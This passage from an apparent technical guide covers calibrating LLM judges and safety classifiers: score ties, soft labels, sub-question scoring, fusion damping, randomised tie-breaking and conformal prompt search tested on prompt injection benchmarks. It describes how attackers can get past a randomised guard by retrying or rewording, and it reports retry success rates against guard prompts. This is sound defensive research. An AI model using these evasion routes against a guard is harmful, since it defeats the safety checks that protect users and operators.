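Reasoning narrowed the judges' distributions here too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for an answer was 0.10 without reasoning and 0.04 with it. A developer who wants both expected scores and written explanations could ask for the score before the explanation.

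*TrustJudge* combines the expected score with a finer scale. It measured how often a judge's scores for two answers contradicted the judge's own direct comparison of them. With Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell from 23.3% with single scores out of 5 to 14.9% with expected scores out of 100. Some of this improvement may not reflect better judgement, because the measure counts two equal scores as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison has a winner. Adding random digits to the scores would break these ties and turn about half of those contradictions into agreements.

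Training on soft labels can also keep a classifier's scores away from 0 and 1. With yes-or-no labels, the training loss on a harmful example keeps falling as the classifier's logit grows, which pushes scores towards 1. A soft label is a probability. If seven out of ten reviewers call an exchange harmful, its label is 0.7, and the loss is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.7. The classifier can therefore learn from the reviewers' disagreement which exchanges are borderline. Replacing every "harmful" label with 0.95 would also make scores less extreme, but it wouldn't provide that information.

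Soft labels take a lot of work to collect because each exchange needs several reviewers, and 60 harmful exchanges are too few to train a classifier. A stronger model could supply probabilities for thousands of exchanges, but the classifier would learn that model's mistakes.

### Asking more questions

A developer without access to probabilities can run the judge several times with some randomness and average its answers. Ten yes-or-no verdicts give 11 possible scores. This helps least at the top of the scale, which is where a strict threshold falls. An exchange that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time has a 35% chance of being called harmful in all ten runs, which would give it the same score as an exchange that the judge always calls harmful.

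*The Score Granularity Gap* varied the questions instead. For each case, a model answered either ten rewordings of the original question or ten narrower sub-questions, and logistic regression combined the answers. With sub-questions, the number of distinct confidence levels rose from at most 13 to as many as 282, and the median from 6 to 228. The largest group of tied cases shrank to 3% of cases in a typical combination of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-5-nano, which still used a single level on all three datasets.

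More levels didn't reliably improve the ranking. Sub-questions increased the area under the precision-recall curve in only 4 of the 25 combinations, and rewordings did so in 9. The gains were mostly in weak models. Rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.80 to 0.95 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On medical questions, sub-questions lowered GPT-4.1-mini from 0.95 to 0.67, while rewordings gave 0.96.

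The study may overstate how often ranking got worse, because its measure seems to be too high when many cases share the same score. GPT-5-nano apparently gave every medical question the same answer with the same confidence, so its scores could not rank the questions, yet its area was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for a random ranking. Results were more even on a different measure, the average error rate as the model decides more cases alone, with the single question doing better in 12 combinations and the sub-questions in 10.

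Fitted weights were essential for the sub-questions. On the sentence test, averaging the ten answers gave an area of 0.46, and logistic regression gave 0.91. A "yes" supported one verdict on some sub-questions and the opposite verdict on others, so the answers cancelled out in a plain average. A guard's developer can reduce this problem by wording every sub-question so that "yes" suggests harm, as in "Does the user name a real target?" But when the researchers aligned the answers in a similar way before averaging, the area was only 0.82.

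The method also needs labelled examples. The study puts the minimum at about 155, of which roughly 55 would come from the rarer class. The 60 harmful exchanges in the example would barely cover this, leaving almost none for measuring recall. The number of calls is easier to control. Asking ten further questions about all traffic would take ten million calls a day, but asking them only about exchanges that the judge scores 1.0 would take about 200,000.

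### Letting another score order the ties

Chegini and colleagues found a combination for reasoning models that takes less computation. They scored each text once with reasoning and once without, and averaged the two scores. Suppose two texts both score 0.999 with reasoning, but 0.45 and 0.75 without it. Their averages are 0.72 and 0.87, so the scores without reasoning determine the order when reasoning has given both texts the same extreme score. Scoring without reasoning adds little computation because the model produces only a verdict.

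They demonstrated this on hallucination detection, the task of recognising answers that their source documents don't support. On the COVID-19 questions, where reasoning had already helped, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 71% to 79%. Across the six datasets, the average generally matched or beat the better of the two. The result is promising for guards, but the main experiment doesn't cover safety classification, where reasoning hurt performance most at strict thresholds.

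A separate source can break ties in the same way. In the example, the developer could keep the judge's four levels and use the probe to rank the exchanges within each level. Suppose a probe threshold flags 40 of the 45 harmful exchanges at the top level and 4 of the 8 benign ones. The guard then has a recall of 67% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with a recall of about 42% when random numbers break the ties.

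The probe has to be informative about these exchanges, and its overall AUROC doesn't measure that. The probe might easily tell bread recipes from ransomware but fail on the harmless malware questions that the judge also scores 1.0. Step 2 of the noise test checks for this. Because exchanges are ranked by level first, even a very high probe score can't lift an exchange above one that the judge places a level higher. If the probe is accurate enough to justify overriding the judge's levels, logistic regression on both scores is a better choice.

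### Damping the fusion rule

When multiplication has driven fused scores to the ends, the developer can average the scores or damp the evidence. Saka used a damping rule that weakens each piece of evidence as the number of pieces, K, grows. For the product of likelihood ratios, it amounts to

log odds = prior log odds + (sum of log likelihood ratios) / √K

In the nine-paragraph court case from the previous section, the prior log odds were 2.18 and the log likelihood ratios added up to −4.16. Dividing that sum by 3, the square root of the number of paragraphs, changes the final log odds from −1.98 to 0.79. This raises the probability of a violation from 12% to 69%, which is on the correct side of 50%.

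Saka reports that damping raised the product's AUROC across the dataset from 0.68 to about 0.81. The simple average did at least as well, at 0.83. The preprint also gives a figure of 0.817 for the undamped product. If that figure is correct, damping restored the spread without improving the ranking.

Damping changes the ranking only if the amount of evidence varies between cases, as it does with court judgments of different lengths. The guard in the example always has three sources, so dividing every sum by √3 does not change the order of the exchanges. It would still separate scores that rounding had merged, but storing the log odds would do that too. Damping could help more in a guard that adds up evidence from every sentence of a conversation, although averaging can miss a short harmful passage, as it can in a probe.

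Neither method can recover differences that are missing from the source scores. If all three sources give two exchanges identical scores, every fusion rule gives them the same result.

### Deciding within a tie

If the scores themselves can't be improved, the developer can still reach a false-positive rate between two levels by flagging a random share of the tied exchanges:

share to flag = (cap − false-positive rate of the levels above) / share of benign exchanges at the tied level

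The judge assigns its top level to 2% of benign exchanges and 75% of harmful ones. To cap the false-positive rate at 1%, the guard flags a random half (1%/2%) of the exchanges at that level, which lowers recall from 75% to 37.5%. On a day's traffic, the guard raises about 10,000 false alarms instead of 20,000 and catches about 37 harmful exchanges instead of 75. Precision stays at 0.37% because random selection discards correct and incorrect flags in equal proportion.

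One objection is that the decision is arbitrary. The guard can block one user's question and allow the same question from another, and the developer cannot give the first user a reason for the difference.

Repeated attempts are a more serious problem. An attacker whose request scores 1.0 has a 50% chance of getting through each time, and an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three tries. The developer can stop exact repeats by computing the coin toss from the text with a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same result. But changing one word produces a new toss. Tying the toss to the account prevents that, but then half of all accounts get through every time their requests score 1.0.

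Accepting the coarse operating point and reviewing the flagged exchanges is usually better. About 20,000 exchanges a day score 1.0, which is far too many for people to check but few enough for a larger model. If that model cleared 95% of the benign ones and confirmed 90% of the harmful ones, the guard's false-positive rate would be 0.1% and its recall 67.5%. Review can't recover the 25% of harmful exchanges that score below 1.0.

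### When the judge gives only a verdict

A judge that answers only "block" or "allow" has one operating point and no threshold to move, but the developer can still change its prompt. A stricter prompt blocks more of both harmful and harmless content, and a looser one blocks less of both, so the developer can search over prompts instead of thresholds. Unlike thresholds, prompts have no natural order, and the developer can learn the effect of a new wording only by testing it.

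Jawad and colleagues describe two ways to run this search with a guaranteed limit on missed attacks. In the simpler method, CPS, a language model writes 20 prompts using training examples. The researchers then test each prompt on separate labelled examples, using Learn-Then-Test with a correction for the number of prompts. Of the prompts that pass, they keep the one that blocks the fewest benign inputs.

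CPS fails if none of the 20 prompts passes, so the other method, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts for up to 20 rounds. In each round, it loosens a prompt that already meets the limit and tightens one that doesn't. To guide the rewriting, it shows the language model some of the errors each prompt made on the training examples. Repeated testing on the same held-out attacks would normally invalidate the guarantee, because the prompts would gradually adapt to those attacks. CRISP avoids this by revealing only coarse results from them and stopping when it has used up a fixed allowance.

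The tests of CPS and CRISP covered two sets of prompt injections, two judges and three limits, for 12 settings in all. In one set, BIPIA, attackers hide instructions in outside material such as web pages. The other, Deepset, contains direct attacks. CPS found no acceptable prompt in 4 of the 12 settings, while CRISP found one in all 12. Every selected prompt stayed within its limit on fresh test data. The table shows CRISP's results with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

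| Limit on missed attacks | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: benign inputs blocked | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: benign inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

The limit works much like a threshold, since loosening it lets more benign inputs through. But the false-positive rates on BIPIA are far too high for a busy chat service, and the method doesn't cap them. Jawad and colleagues leave open the problem of limiting both kinds of error at once.

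The example's labelled set is also small for this purpose. With 20 prompts, a 10% limit on the miss rate and 90% confidence, a prompt passes only if it catches all 60 harmful exchanges. Writing the prompts requires harmful examples too. If the developer kept 30 for testing, even a prompt that caught all 30 could be guaranteed only a miss rate of at most 16%.

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who retry, so the researchers tested retries separately on BIPIA, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With a prompt from MIPROv2, a standard optimiser that sets no limit on misses, 80% of attacks succeeded within 40 tries. With CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit, at most 7% succeeded within 100 tries. CRISP's prompt also blocked 42% of benign inputs, which probably explains much of its resistance.
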